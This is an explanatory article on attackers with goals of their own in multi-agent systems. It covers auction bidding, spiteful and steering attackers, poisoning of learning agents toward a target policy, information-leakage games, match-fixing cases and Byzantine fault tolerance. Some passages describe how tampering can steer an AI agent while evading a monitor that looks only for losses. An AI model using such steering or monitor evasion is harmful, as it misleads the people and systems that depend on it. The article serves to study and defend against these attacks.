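# Attackers with goals of their own in multi-agent systems, and how they differ from competitors

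## What is an attacker with a separate goal?

In a multi-agent system, two or more decision-makers act in one environment and affect each other's results. Auctions, financial markets and team games are examples, and software now makes many of the decisions in them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for networks of autonomous AI agents that may hold private information and that interact by sending messages or changing their shared environment.

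The designers of a multi-agent system usually know or assume what each agent wants, such as a bidder who wants to buy cheaply or a player who wants to win. An attacker with a separate goal joins or watches the system for a purpose the designers did not account for. It may want to learn a secret from how another agent plays, make other agents adopt a certain behaviour, or lose on purpose because someone outside the system will pay it to. It can score badly in the game and still achieve its goal.

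### Agents, policies and rewards

Online advertising is an everyday example. Each time a user opens a web page with an advertising slot, advertisers bid for it, and many leave the bidding to software. As *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes, the advertiser sets a broad goal and some limits, such as getting as many clicks as possible within a daily budget. The software predicts how well the advertisement would do in each slot and turns the goal into a separate bid for every auction.

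Software of this sort is an agent. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. An automated bidder perceives data about the page and past prices, and acts by bidding. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. One policy that Aggarwal and colleagues describe for a bidder with a fixed budget is to bid the slot's value divided by 1 + α, where α represents how scarce the budget is. If α is 0.25, the bidder bids 8 cents for a slot worth 10 cents. If the bidder spends faster than its budget allows, the software raises α, which lowers later bids.

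An agent's reward, which game theorists call its payoff, is the number it tries to maximize. For a bidder, this is usually the total value of the slots it wins minus what it pays for them. A common alternative counts only the value and limits spending separately, which suits advertisers who find it hard to state values in money. A participant is an agent that the system was designed for and whose reward the designers know or assume.

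Rewards also determine whether a multi-agent environment is cooperative, competitive or mixed, in the classification used in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on learning agents (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023). In a cooperative setting the agents share one reward, as when several automated bidders buy slots for the same advertiser. In a competitive setting one agent gains at another's expense. The strictest form is the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain exactly equals the other's loss. A mixed setting has elements of both. For example, two advertisers might each run a team of bidders that share a reward and compete with the other team.

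The bidders in an ad auction compete, but their game is not zero-sum. If one bidder pushes up the price that another pays, the extra money goes to the seller, and the bidder who raised the price gains nothing. A competitor is a participant that seeks its own reward, at others' expense where the rules make it so. It therefore has no reason to push up a price that somebody else will pay, though other kinds of bidder may.

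### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Nodari describes these parts for an attack on a learning agent, the victim. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the "white-box" case, in which the attacker knows the victim's algorithm and every parameter, to the "black-box" case, in which it sees only what any outsider could see. Realistic attackers often fall between the two. Capability depends on whether the attacker can interfere with the victim while it is still learning or only once it is in use, and on whether the attacker can insert data or only read it.

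An attacker may have a goal other than making the victim fail, although failure is the goal most commonly assumed. Nodari gives the example of an agent that manages investments. A business rival might want the agent to make bad investments of any kind. Another attacker might want it to keep buying into companies that the attacker controls, whatever their quality. Both could tamper with the same data, but the rival succeeds only if the victim loses money. The second attacker succeeds even in a year when those companies prosper and the victim makes a profit, and a monitor that looks only for losses would then miss the attack.

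Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list a wide range of possible attackers, including states, criminal organisations, corporate competitors, ideological groups and security researchers. These attackers may use similar techniques, but their incentives and tolerance for risk differ greatly. A human operator may set the attacker's goal, a badly designed reward may produce it during learning, or a person may set a broad aim and leave the agent to work out the rest. The damage can look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ, since tighter access controls help against a hostile operator but do little about a faulty reward.

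### What a bidder might want

Suppose a website sells a slot by a sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The slot is worth 10 cents to bidder A and 6 cents to bidder B, and each bids that amount. A wins, pays 6 cents and has a payoff of 4 cents. B pays nothing and has a payoff of 0.

If B is a competitor, it can't do any better, because to win it would have to outbid A and pay 10 cents for an item worth 6. B wants to get the item for less than its value and doesn't care about A's payoff.

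A malicious player wants other players to lose, whether or not it gains anything in the game. If B is malicious, it could raise its bid to 9 cents. A still wins but now pays 9, so A's payoff drops from 4 to 1 while B's stays at 0. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) point out in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* that losing bidders in a second-price auction can generally do this, as long as they stay below the winning bid. B needs some knowledge of its rival to do this safely. If the slot were worth only 8 cents to A, B's bid of 9 would win, and B would pay 8 cents for a slot worth 6 to it.

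A third possible aim is steering, which means making rivals settle on a bidding habit that the attacker has chosen. Automated bidders learn from their results, so anyone who can influence the results can influence what they learn. Suppose that B's owner also runs a website and wants A's software to favour the slots there, even if they perform poorly. The behaviour that B tries to teach A is called the target policy. B succeeds to the extent that A follows this policy, regardless of how many slots B wins.

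Whether steering counts as an attack depends on who chose the target and whom it harms. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies, in theory, how a mediator outside a game can use payments to move learning players towards an equilibrium picked in advance. (An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own policy.) The mediator in this set-up need not be hostile to the players.

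Finally, B might want information. What a slot is worth to A is a private type, a fact about an agent that others do not see but that affects how it plays. Bids reveal some of this information, and the auction's format determines how much and to whom. Gao and Tang (2025) explain in *Private From Whom?* that in the sealed-bid second-price auction, the auctioneer learns every bidder's value, and the winner learns the second-highest value from the price it pays. The losers learn only that the winner's value is higher than their own.

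Firms have ordinary commercial reasons to mind if their bids reveal their valuations. Gao and Tang cite an older observation by Rothkopf and colleagues that a bid can show a firm's later negotiating partners "precisely how much it can yield". A company that has won a construction contract must still bargain with subcontractors and unions, who would be glad to know how much room it has. A supplier who followed the auction for this reason would not care who won and would not need to disturb anyone's play, so some common definitions of an attack would exclude it. Standen and colleagues, for instance, count as attacks only manipulations that reduce the target's performance and cause it to act irrationally or against its own interest, whereas a firm whose valuation leaks may bid perfectly throughout.

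### Which of these goals are separate

Winning the item cheaply is a participant's goal. Steering and information count as separate goals when the attacker wants them for their own sake or for some use outside the game, but they can also be tools of ordinary competition. A bidder that teaches its rival to stay out of evening auctions, so as to buy the evening slots cheaply itself, is still a competitor. *Utility/Privacy Trade-off through the lens of Optimal Transport* (2019) deals with repeated ad auctions, where a firm that always bids truthfully exposes the whole distribution of its values. A rival could use that knowledge to bid more or less aggressively in later rounds, which is competition, or to move into new markets, where the benefit lies outside the auction. A working test is whether the attacker's final aim, whatever its method, could be the reward of some participant. If it could,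 the attacker is a competitor.

Malice is a borderline case, and a little algebra shows why. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) includes a model of spiteful bidders in which each has a weight α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α of the budget rule above) and tries to maximise

(1 − α) × own payoff − α × the sum of the rivals' payoffs.

A bidder is purely selfish at α = 0 and completely malicious at α = 1. In the example above, B's payoff is 0 whether it bids 6 or 9, while A's falls from 4 to 1. B's score therefore rises from −4α to −α, so any α above zero makes the higher bid attractive when B knows A's bid. A bidder with a small α is mostly a competitor, and no natural point on the scale separates competitors from malicious players.

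In a two-player zero-sum game, the weight α makes no difference. The rival's payoff is the player's own with the sign reversed, so the formula becomes (1 − α) × own payoff + α × own payoff, which equals the player's own payoff. In chess, a player who wants to win and a player who wants the opponent to lose have the same goal. Malice is a separate goal only where hurting others and helping oneself can require different actions, as in the auction.

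Rivalry outside the game also makes attackers harder to distinguish from competitors. Aradhye and colleagues begin with Israel's auction of 5G radio spectrum in August 2020, in which the Cellcom group had to pay 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive publicly accused the other bidders of choosing to hurt his company. Cellcom also went to court over the auction's design, which it said allowed spiteful bidding, and lost. Whether or not the accusation was true, the bidders also compete for telephone customers, so they may benefit when a rival overpays for spectrum. A bidder that raises Cellcom's price for this reason looks malicious if we consider only the auction, but its behavior is ordinary competition in the wider market. The regulator that runs the auction almost certainly knows about that market, which makes it harder to say that the bidder's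 goal lies outside the rewards the designers had in mind.

### A stake outside the game

Match-fixing is the familiar case of a player pursuing a goal outside the game. According to LB.ua's *ОГП* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, a court in Ukraine convicted an e-sports player who had deliberately lost official matches of the football video game FIFA. Prosecutors said a group of six people, four of them players, arranged results in advance and bet on them with legal and illegal bookmakers between November 2022 and October 2024. The group paid the convicted player a total of 8,976 dollars for throwing three matches on one day in December 2022 and another in March 2023. He admitted guilt, and the court released him on probation.

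Each of those matches was a failure under the tournament's scoring, but the player's reward came from a betting market outside the game. He was not spiteful towards his opponents, who won, and he did not need to learn anything about them or change how they played. An outside stake like this is the clearest kind of separate goal because nobody could work it out from the tournament's rules.

An attacker's outside stake need not depend on the result. The Standard's *Two footballers and betting agent convicted in major Hong Kong match-fixing scandal* reports that a Hong Kong court convicted the three in May 2026 over a scheme that affected more than thirty matches. The group sometimes lost games on purpose and sometimes fixed details such as the number of corner kicks. A team can deliver the agreed number of corners and still win, in which case the league table looks normal. The Council of Europe's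 2014 convention on match-fixing covers such cases, because it defines manipulation as an intentional and improper alteration of the result "or the course" of a competition to gain an undue advantage "for oneself or for others".

### Position and goal

An attacker's position in a system is separate from its goal. It may take over an existing participant, for example by breaking into the software that bids for an advertiser. It may also join as a new bidder, or only observe without acting. A new bidder pays for the slots it wins, so wild bidding soon becomes expensive. An attacker that has taken over an advertiser's software spends the advertiser's budget, and can therefore afford bids that no honest participant would make.

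Attackers with the same goal can hold different positions in a system. Stein, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Auctions Compromise Bidder Information*, set out a threat model in which the attacker wants to recover bidders' private valuations from an auction's published allocations and payments. The attacker may be an outside observer who knows none of the bids, or a bidder who knows its own. Blum, Mansour and Morgenstern (2014), in *Learning Valuation Distributions from Partial Observation*, combine the two roles in a single learner that sees who wins each round of a repeated auction and can also submit bids. The learner can use its bids to find out about the others. If it wins with a bid of 7 cents, it knows that nobody else bid more than 7, and over many rounds it can estimate how much the others are willing to pay.

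One position can also serve many goals. An attacker who controls A's bidding software could use it to push up other firms' prices, to report A's valuations to a supplier, or to lose on purpose for a fee. But position limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who can only observe can read valuations but cannot raise anyone's price. An outsider with money can do more, as when match-fixers pay a player to make the moves for them.

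Attackers can also hold several positions at once. In the Hong Kong case, one of the footballers signalled from the pitch to betting agents in the stands, so the scheme needed both a participant and observers. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, when attackers control several nodes of a network, security analysts usually assume the worst case, in which all of them collude and amount to a single, very powerful adversary. This assumption concerns the adversary's capability and doesn't specify its goal.

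## How does such an attacker differ from a competitor?

A formal description of a game includes what each player wants. If an attacker with a separate goal differs from a competitor in more than name, the difference should appear either in that description or in what the other players know about it.

### Where a model records each agent's goal

A stochastic game is one standard way to describe agents in a shared environment. Standen and colleagues define it by a set of agents, a set of environment states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted. In an ad auction, the state could be the slot on offer and every bidder's remaining budget, and the actions would be bids.

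A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, describes a team of agents that share one reward function but each see only their own observations instead of the whole state. Several bidders that buy ad slots for one advertiser on different websites are an example, if each sees only the traffic on its own site.

Standen and colleagues point out that a Dec-POMDP cannot represent an adversary, because it has no competing reward that could give one agent a reason to hurt the others. Some of the attack research they surveyed still uses Dec-POMDPs, and much more uses the single-agent version, the Markov decision process. In that work, the attacker is not part of the formal model.

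Suppose an intruder takes over one of the advertiser's bidders and makes it waste the budget. The designers chose the other bidders' policies on the assumption that every teammate has the same goal, and a Dec-POMDP can't represent a bidder with a different goal because all its agents share one reward function. A stochastic game can include the captured bidder because it allows each agent its own reward function, but someone still has to specify that function.

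### When "I win" and "you lose" are one goal

The missing function is easy to fill in for a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, where winning and making the opponent lose are the same goal. They are also the same goal in some games whose payoffs do not literally add up to zero. Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive if the players always rank outcomes in opposite orders, including gambles between outcomes. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, prove that in every such game

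player 2's payoff = β − α × player 1's payoff,

where α is a positive number and β is any number. Changing α and β changes the units of the payoff but not which policy is best, so the game is zero-sum in all but its units.

The condition about gambles excludes some games that look like pure conflict. In league football, a win earns three points, a draw one and a loss none. The two teams rank these results in opposite orders, but together they earn two points from a draw and three from any other result. Both teams would therefore prefer a coin toss for the win, worth 1.5 points on average to each, to a certain draw.

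When a win earns three points, a draw one and a loss none, a team that wants points may need to play differently from a team that only wants its opponent to have few. Suppose the score is level near the end, defending would secure a draw, and all-out attack would lead to a win or a loss with equal probability. The team that wants points should attack, because attacking earns it 1.5 points on average and a draw earns it 1. The team that only wants its opponent to have few points should defend, because attacking gives the opponent 1.5 points on average and a draw gives it 1.

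With three or more players, harming another player and gaining for oneself are different goals even when the total payoff is fixed. If there are only two players, one player's loss has to be the other's gain, but with three it may go to somebody else. When the malicious bidder B raised A's price in the second-price auction of the previous section, the 3 cents that A lost went to the seller. If the seller is counted as a player, the payoffs add up to 10 cents whether or not B raises the price. The theorem of Khan and colleagues therefore covers only two players, and auctions and markets usually have more.

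### The attacker as one more player

One objection to treating separate goals as their own category is that a model can include any attacker as an additional player, with a reward function that describes its aim. A footballer who throws matches has a reward that includes a fee for losing, and a spy has a reward that rises with what it learns. The result is an ordinary game with one more player. On this view, a "separate" goal differs from a competitor's goal only in that the designers forgot to list it.

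Some researchers treat attacks as a form of competition. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error, using the rewards it receives. Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) argue in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* that training such an agent under attack is much like training it among agents with competing goals. The adversary typically tries to minimise the victim's return, so they treat the adversary's reward as the opposite of the victim's.

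*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models such an attacker in detail. At each time step the environment enters a state, the victim receives an observation, the environment receives the victim's action, and the victim receives a reward. The attacker can tamper with the information at each of these four points, within limits that keep the attack possible or hard to notice. The attacker has its own reward function, g(s, a, r), which depends on the state s, the victim's action a and the victim's reward r.

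An attacker that wants to do as much damage as possible has g = −r. An attacker that wants the victim to follow a target policy has g = 1 when the victim's action matches that policy and g = 0 otherwise. The second form fits Nodari's example of an attacker that wants an investment agent to keep buying shares in the attacker's companies. If the victim's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and the same algorithms solve it for either goal.

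The objection is largely right mathematically, because nothing in the form of a stochastic game marks one reward function as a participant's and another as an attacker's. In practice, though, a defender who wants to use the enlarged game has to specify g, which the attacker knows but the defender usually does not. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network intruder, who may look for payment details if they want money, or head for a computer that controls physical equipment if they want disruption.

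Not knowing the attacker's reward matters less if the victim cares only about its own. McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a game in which the victim first commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses its best attack on it. A victim that prepares for g = −r has prepared for the attacker that hurts its reward most. No other attacker with the same powers can push the victim's expected reward below the level this defence guarantees, whether that attacker wants damage, a target policy or a fee from outside the game. Preparing for one particular target policy gives no such guarantee, since an attacker with another aim may do more damage. The defender's ignorance of the attacker's reward is therefore not enough by itself to distinguish such an attacker from a competitor.

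A stronger reply is that the victim's reward can leave out some harms. The construction firm from the previous section may do as well as it hoped in the auction and still lose money later to subcontractors who watched the auction. A worst-case guarantee ensures a minimum payoff in the auction but doesn't limit the later loss, because it was calculated without that loss.

A fair defense of the objection is that the firm should include the later loss in its reward, which would turn the watching subcontractor into a competitor in a larger game. But the firm can do this only if it foresees the harm and quantifies it. Otherwise, the policy with the best guarantee may be the one that serves the attacker best.

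### A game with a secret

In the following game, the player can secure the best guaranteed payoff in a single round only by completely revealing its private type. The type is A or B, each with probability 1/2. The player picks H or T and, at the same time, an opponent who does not know the type picks h or t. The opponent then pays the player an amount that depends on both choices and the type.

| Type and move | Opponent picks h | Opponent picks t |
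|---|---|---|
| A plays H | 2 | 0 |
| A plays T | 0 | 1 |
| B plays H | 1 | 0 |
| B plays T | 0 | 2 |

The game is zero-sum because the player receives exactly what the opponent pays. A third party records the payments, so the opponent sees the moves but cannot infer the player's type from the payments.

Let a be the probability that type A plays H, and b the probability that type B plays H. Averaged over the two types, the player's expected payoff is

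- a + b/2 if the opponent picks h
- (1 − a)/2 + (1 − b) if the opponent picks t.

The guarantee is the smaller of these two numbers, so it can't exceed their average, which is 3/4 + (a − b)/4. This average is largest when a = 1 and b = 0, where it and both payoffs equal 1. So the best guarantee is 1, and the player reaches it only if type A always plays H and type B always plays T. Anyone who knows this policy and sees the move then knows the type. Before the move, the two types were equally likely to the observer, so the player has leaked 1 bit.

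This guarantee holds only on average over the types. If the opponent picks t, type A receives 0 and type B receives 2, so a player that already knows it is type A is not guaranteed to receive 1 in that round.

To hide the type completely, both types have to play H with the same probability, a. The payoffs are then 1.5a and 1.5(1 − a). The smaller one is largest at a = 1/2, where it is 0.75, a quarter less than the best guarantee without complete secrecy.

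The player can also choose something in between, where type A plays H with probability 1/2 + d and type B plays H with probability 1/2 − d, for some d between 0 and 1/2. Both payoffs then equal 0.75 + d/2. An observer who guesses A after H and B after T is right with probability q = 1/2 + d, and the leakage is 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits.

| d | Guaranteed payoff | Accuracy of the observer's best guess | Leakage in bits |
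|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

No other policy gives a higher guarantee for the same accuracy, because the accuracy and the upper limit on the guarantee both depend only on the gap between a and b. Each extra percentage point of accuracy the player concedes raises its guarantee by 0.005.

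Under the best single-round policy, the player's move reveals the player's type to the opponent. A competitor wants to keep the player's payoff as low as possible, and it can't use this knowledge because the round is already over. A spy who wants to sell the type to somebody else, however, now has what it needs. The player's average payoff under this policy is 1 whether the opponent picks h or t, so the spy can copy the competitor's choice without revealing its purpose. It could also watch from outside while somebody else plays.

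### The same game without end

If the two play repeatedly and the player's type stays the same, the secret becomes useful to the competitor. Suppose the competitor learns that the player is type A. The player can no longer rely on playing H every time, because the competitor would answer with t and lose nothing. The player's best strategy is now to play H with probability 1/3, which yields 2/3 on average against either reply. By symmetry, type B also gets 2/3.

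A player that reveals its type in the first round can therefore secure 1 in that round and 2/3 in each later one, while a player that hides its type throughout secures 0.75 in every round. After three rounds, revealing gives the higher total, 2.33 against 2.25. The totals are equal at 3 after four rounds, and hiding gives the higher total from the fifth round onward.

These are only two of many possible plans. The player might give away a little in each round, or reveal its type after a long delay. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced games of this kind in the 1960s and found the best that any plan can achieve in the long run. Their first step, which Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out, is to ask what the player would earn if it made no use of its knowledge at all. Let p be the probability that the opponent assigns to type A. Both sides then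 face the average of the two payoff tables, in which (H, h) pays 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p and (T, t) pays p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The player makes the opponent indifferent between h and t by playing H with probability (2 − p)/3, and secures

u(p) = (1 + p)(2 − p)/3.

This is 0.75 at p = 1/2 and 2/3 at p = 0 or p = 1.

The player can also release information on purpose. By making its moves depend on its type, it can shift the opponent's belief, but the possible new beliefs must average out to the starting belief, weighted by their chances. For instance, it could play so that p moves from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chances, and earn the average of u(1/4) and u(3/4). The most that a player can get from any such split is given by the concave envelope of u, the lowest curve that lies on or above u and never bends upwards. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the endless game, measured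 as the average payoff per round, is this envelope at the starting belief.

Here u is strictly concave, so the envelope is u itself and any split of the belief lowers the payoff. The value at p = 1/2 is 0.75, which the player gets by tossing a fair coin in every round, whatever its type. Moving the belief to 1/4 or 3/4 yields 0.729, and revealing the type yields 0.667.

Renault also explains why leaking information slowly is no better. An opponent who knows the player's policy can update its belief after each move. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, the belief can't keep moving by large amounts forever. Once it has nearly settled, the player is effectively no longer using its knowledge, and earns at most about the value of u at that belief. In the game above, a tilt of d = 0.1 would raise the guarantee for a single round to 0.80. If the player kept using this tilt, the rival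 would become almost certain of the type over enough rounds, and the extra income would disappear.

Using the long-run average is a modelling choice, and the result changes if the last round is known. A player that hides for n − 1 rounds and then reveals its type in round n secures a total of 0.75(n − 1) + 1, which is more than it would get by hiding throughout, because the opponent has no later round to use what it has learnt. A spy only has to wait for the last round to gain from this move, while a competitor gains nothing from it.

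*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) repeats Aumann and Maschler's reasons for using the average. Players may not know when the game will end, or may find it too cumbersome to plan around the end, and policies that do well by the average also do nearly as well in every sufficiently long game. The paper then extends part of the result to any payoff that depends only on long-run behaviour, showing that the envelope still gives the most the informed player can secure. For some of these payoffs, however, the opponent has no single policy that holds the player to that amount. When the payoff can depend on the early rounds, the formula can fail.

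*Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* ("SR" stands for short-run) shows that a patient player who knows the secret earns the same against a series of opponents who each stay only briefly as against a single lasting rival, provided they can all see the earlier moves. In an auction with a public record, newcomers could learn from a firm's earlier bids against others.

### When a rival has little use for the secret

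The player in the endless game hides its type completely, so a spy would learn nothing about it. That protection is a side effect of the game's payoffs. Renault gives two other endlessly repeated games, also with two equally likely types, in which the best policy reveals information about the player's type.

In one game, the player's best possible payoff is 0, and each type has a move that guarantees it whatever the opponent does. Type A should always play the top row of its table, and type B the bottom row. The first move reveals the player's type, but the opponent can't use that information to lower the player's payoff. A player that cares only about payoff therefore has no reason to hide its type, so an attacker that wants to learn the type does so in the first round.

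In the other game, the player does best by leaving the opponent fairly sure of its type but not certain. One of the opponent's three moves holds the player to 0 if the player is type A, another does so if the player is type B, and the third does so if the opponent has no idea which type it faces. The player therefore earns 0 if it reveals everything or nothing. Instead, type A commits to the top row for the whole game with probability 3/4 and to the bottom row otherwise, and type B does the reverse. After seeing one move, the opponent assigns a probability of 3/4 to one of the types. None of its three moves works well at that belief, so the player secures 1 per round.

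The observer's accuracy in this game rises from 50% to 75%, a leak of 0.19 bits, and then stays there because the later moves reveal nothing more. Castellon Koltun and colleagues find more generally that the informed player can secure its maximum by releasing information only once, at the start.

These games show that a player who maximises payoff protects a secret only to the extent that losing it would lower that payoff. In the coin-tossing game, secrecy is worth 0.083 per round, the difference between 0.75 and 0.667, so the player keeps the secret. When secrecy is worth nothing, the player gives the secret away, and when a partial leak raises the payoff, the player leaks exactly that much. The player considers what a competitor could do with the secret inside the game, but not what the secret is worth elsewhere.

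A competitor wants a secret as a means to another goal. Zhang and colleagues study a network defender who watches an intruder's moves to work out what the intruder is after. The intruder's intent is the secret, and the intruder may act to keep it unclear. The defender's final aim is to choose the best defence. Similarly, *Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (Miehling, Dong and colleagues, 2019) mentions a merchant who estimates from browsing patterns how much a user would pay, in order to set the most profitable price. If every possible estimate led to the same price, the merchant would have no use for the estimate.

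Within the game, an attacker with a separate goal aims to learn the secret itself, not to use it to play better. It still wants the secret after the last round, or once knowing it no longer affects anyone's best move. A defence that makes the secret useless to a competitor therefore does not reduce this attacker's incentive to learn it.

### Putting a price on the secret

The bookkeeping objection also applies to a spy, which can be modelled as a player whose reward is the amount it learns. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) constructs games of this type. The attacker tries to maximise leakage and the defender tries to minimise it, so the game is zero-sum, with payoffs in information instead of money.

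In standard game theory, the payoff of a random mixture of policies is the average of their separate payoffs, but the attacker's reward in these games does not follow this rule. In the game with types A and B, suppose that A plays H and B plays T under one policy, and that they swap under another. The player earns 1 on average under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, whichever move the opponent makes. If the player privately tosses a coin to choose between them, it earns the average, 0.75. Each policy by itself leaks 1 bit to an observer who knows that the player is using it, but the private mixture leaks nothing, because each type now plays H half the time.

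Alvim and colleagues prove that mixing never leaks more than the average and may leak less. The main results of game theory still hold. An equilibrium exists, and the least leakage the defender can ensure equals the most the attacker can ensure. So the objection holds even for spies, but the added player needs a different kind of reward. The form g(s, a, r) that McMahan and colleagues use for damage and target policies doesn't work unchanged, because leakage can't be computed from one state, one action and one reward. Whether an observer learns anything from the move H depends on how often the other type would have made it.

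An attacker that can act as well as watch may have to randomise too. Alvim and colleagues adapt a well-known puzzle in which Don wants to find out whether he is richer than Alice without letting her learn his wealth. A trusted server compares their fortunes, each of which is either 0 or 1. Alice chooses the number she enters, and Don secretly chooses between two versions of the program. Two of the four combinations reveal Don's wealth to Alice if she intercepts the answer, and the other two reveal nothing. If Alice always entered the same number, Don could pick the program that is safe against it, and if Don always used the same program, Alice could pick the number that exposes him.

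Only leakage is at stake in these games, whereas a bidding firm also wants to win contracts. Suppose the player in the two-type game subtracts a penalty from its payoff for the information it reveals. If the penalty is 0.5 per bit, the best single-round policy is d = 1/6, which gives the player 0.833 before the penalty and the observer an accuracy of 67%. If the penalty is instead proportional to the observer's accuracy, the player should reveal everything when the penalty is below 0.005 per percentage point and nothing when it is above that.

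So the firm needs to put a price on the secret and measure how much of it has leaked, and the right measure depends on who would use the secret. A subcontractor who must make one all-or-nothing offer, for example, cares how often its best guess of the firm's valuation is correct. The firm can set a sensible price only if it knows who might want its valuation and what they would do with it, and the rules of the auction include neither fact.

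## What happens when some players want to do harm?

Computer scientists and game theorists started with different ideas of who might misbehave in a shared system, according to Halpern's talk slides, *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. Work on distributed computing and cryptography divided agents into good ones, which follow the protocol, and bad ones, which do all they can to subvert it. Game theory assumed that every agent is rational and tries to maximise its own payoff.

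A malicious player doesn't fit either picture well. It has a goal and may plan as carefully as any competitor, but the fines and rewards that influence selfish players may not affect it. Azouvi and Hicks point out in *SoK: Tools for Game Theoretic Models of Security for Cryptocurrencies* that security researchers usually don't specify how much an adversary values success, because a defence should ideally hold against any adversary. Game theorists need that value to predict what a player will do.

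### Byzantine faults and the BAR model

Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the faulty component may do anything, including crash, lose data or send different messages to different neighbours. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The designer assumes nothing about why a component misbehaves, so the same defence covers accidents and sabotage, but the designer has to assume a limit on how many components are faulty.

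That limit is hard to justify when the components belong to different people. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) considers a backup service whose members store copies of each other's files. Every member might prefer to save disk space by quietly deleting other people's files, so a model that treats all misbehaviour as Byzantine would have to allow for a service with no correct members. But one broken or hostile machine may be enough to disrupt a service designed only for selfish members.

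The BAR model has three kinds of member. Altruistic members follow the protocol even when they could gain by deviating. Rational members have payoffs that the designers know, and they deviate only if this raises their payoff. Byzantine members may deviate in any way, because they are broken or because they have an unknown goal, such as harming the system or its users.

The backup service uses incentives to control rational members. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a response containing the wrong data, the two messages together prove its misbehaviour, and the others can punish it. Members can also impose extra work on one that answers late. These measures may not deter a Byzantine member, so the protocol has to work despite it, and the guarantees hold only if at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members are Byzantine, which is 166 in a dormitory of 500 students. A trusted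 authority controls admission, which stops one person from joining under hundreds of names.

The Byzantine class is a catch-all. *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, by Martin, Aiyer and colleagues, describes rational nodes as deviating for their own benefit and Byzantine nodes as deviating "for any other reason". Aiyer and colleagues also count rational members that collude as Byzantine, because their model of rational behaviour doesn't cover collusion. An attacker with a separate goal belongs in this class too, whatever the goal. But the protocol protects only the properties its designers listed. For example, a guarantee that members can recover their files does not limit who reads them.

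### A network with one liar

The BAR model is a basis for designing protocols, but it doesn't measure how much damage malicious players do. Researchers have studied that damage in the inoculation game, which Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy introduced. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman, 2023) gives the game's general form. Each of n computers in a network either buys protection at a cost C or risks a loss L from infection. A virus then starts at a random computer. If that computer is unprotected, the virus spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach without passing through a protected one.

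A computer in a connected group of k unprotected computers catches the virus with probability k/n, so its expected loss is L × k/n. A selfish owner buys protection when this exceeds C, that is, when

k > Cn/L.

With n = 100, C = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is a group of 10. In one example, the computers form a line in which numbers 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 100 are protected, with nine groups of 10 unprotected computers between them. Each unprotected computer has an expected loss of 10 × 10/100 = 1.0, which equals the price of protection, so its owner has no reason to change. A protected computer that dropped its protection would be in a group of at least 11 and have an expected loss of at least 1.1. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium. Its total cost is 10 for protection plus 90 in expected losses, or 100.

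If the owners cooperated and protected 32 well-spaced computers, the unprotected computers would be left in groups of two or three, and the total cost would fall to 46.2. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost that cooperation could achieve. No equilibrium on this line costs more than 100, because any owner can limit their cost to 1 by buying protection. The price of anarchy is therefore 100/46.2, or about 2.2.

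Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, in *When Selfish Meets Evil* (2006), added malicious players who claim to be protected but are not to this game. If computer 12 is malicious, it joins the groups on either side into one group of 21, and each member's expected loss rises from 1.0 to 2.1. The 20 honest members don't buy protection because they still believe they are in groups of 10.

The price of malice is the cost of the worst equilibrium with a given number of malicious players divided by the cost of the worst equilibrium without any. Moscibroda and colleagues leave the malicious players' own costs out of the total. Otherwise a malicious player could make the figure as bad as it liked by hurting only itself. On the line, the 99 honest owners now pay 121 in total, so the price of malice is 1.21. It rises quickly if neighbouring protected computers are also liars:

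| Liars | Size of the joined group | Expected loss of each honest member | Total cost to honest owners | Price of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 21 | 2.1 | 121 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 32 | 3.2 | 164 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 54 | 5.4 | 316 | 3.16 |
| 8 | 98 | 9.8 | 884 | 8.84 |

Each new liar adds computers to the group and raises the loss of everyone already in it. Moscibroda and colleagues find a similar pattern on a grid, where the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the number of liars until there are about L/2 of them. Beyond that point, the liars can connect all the unprotected computers.

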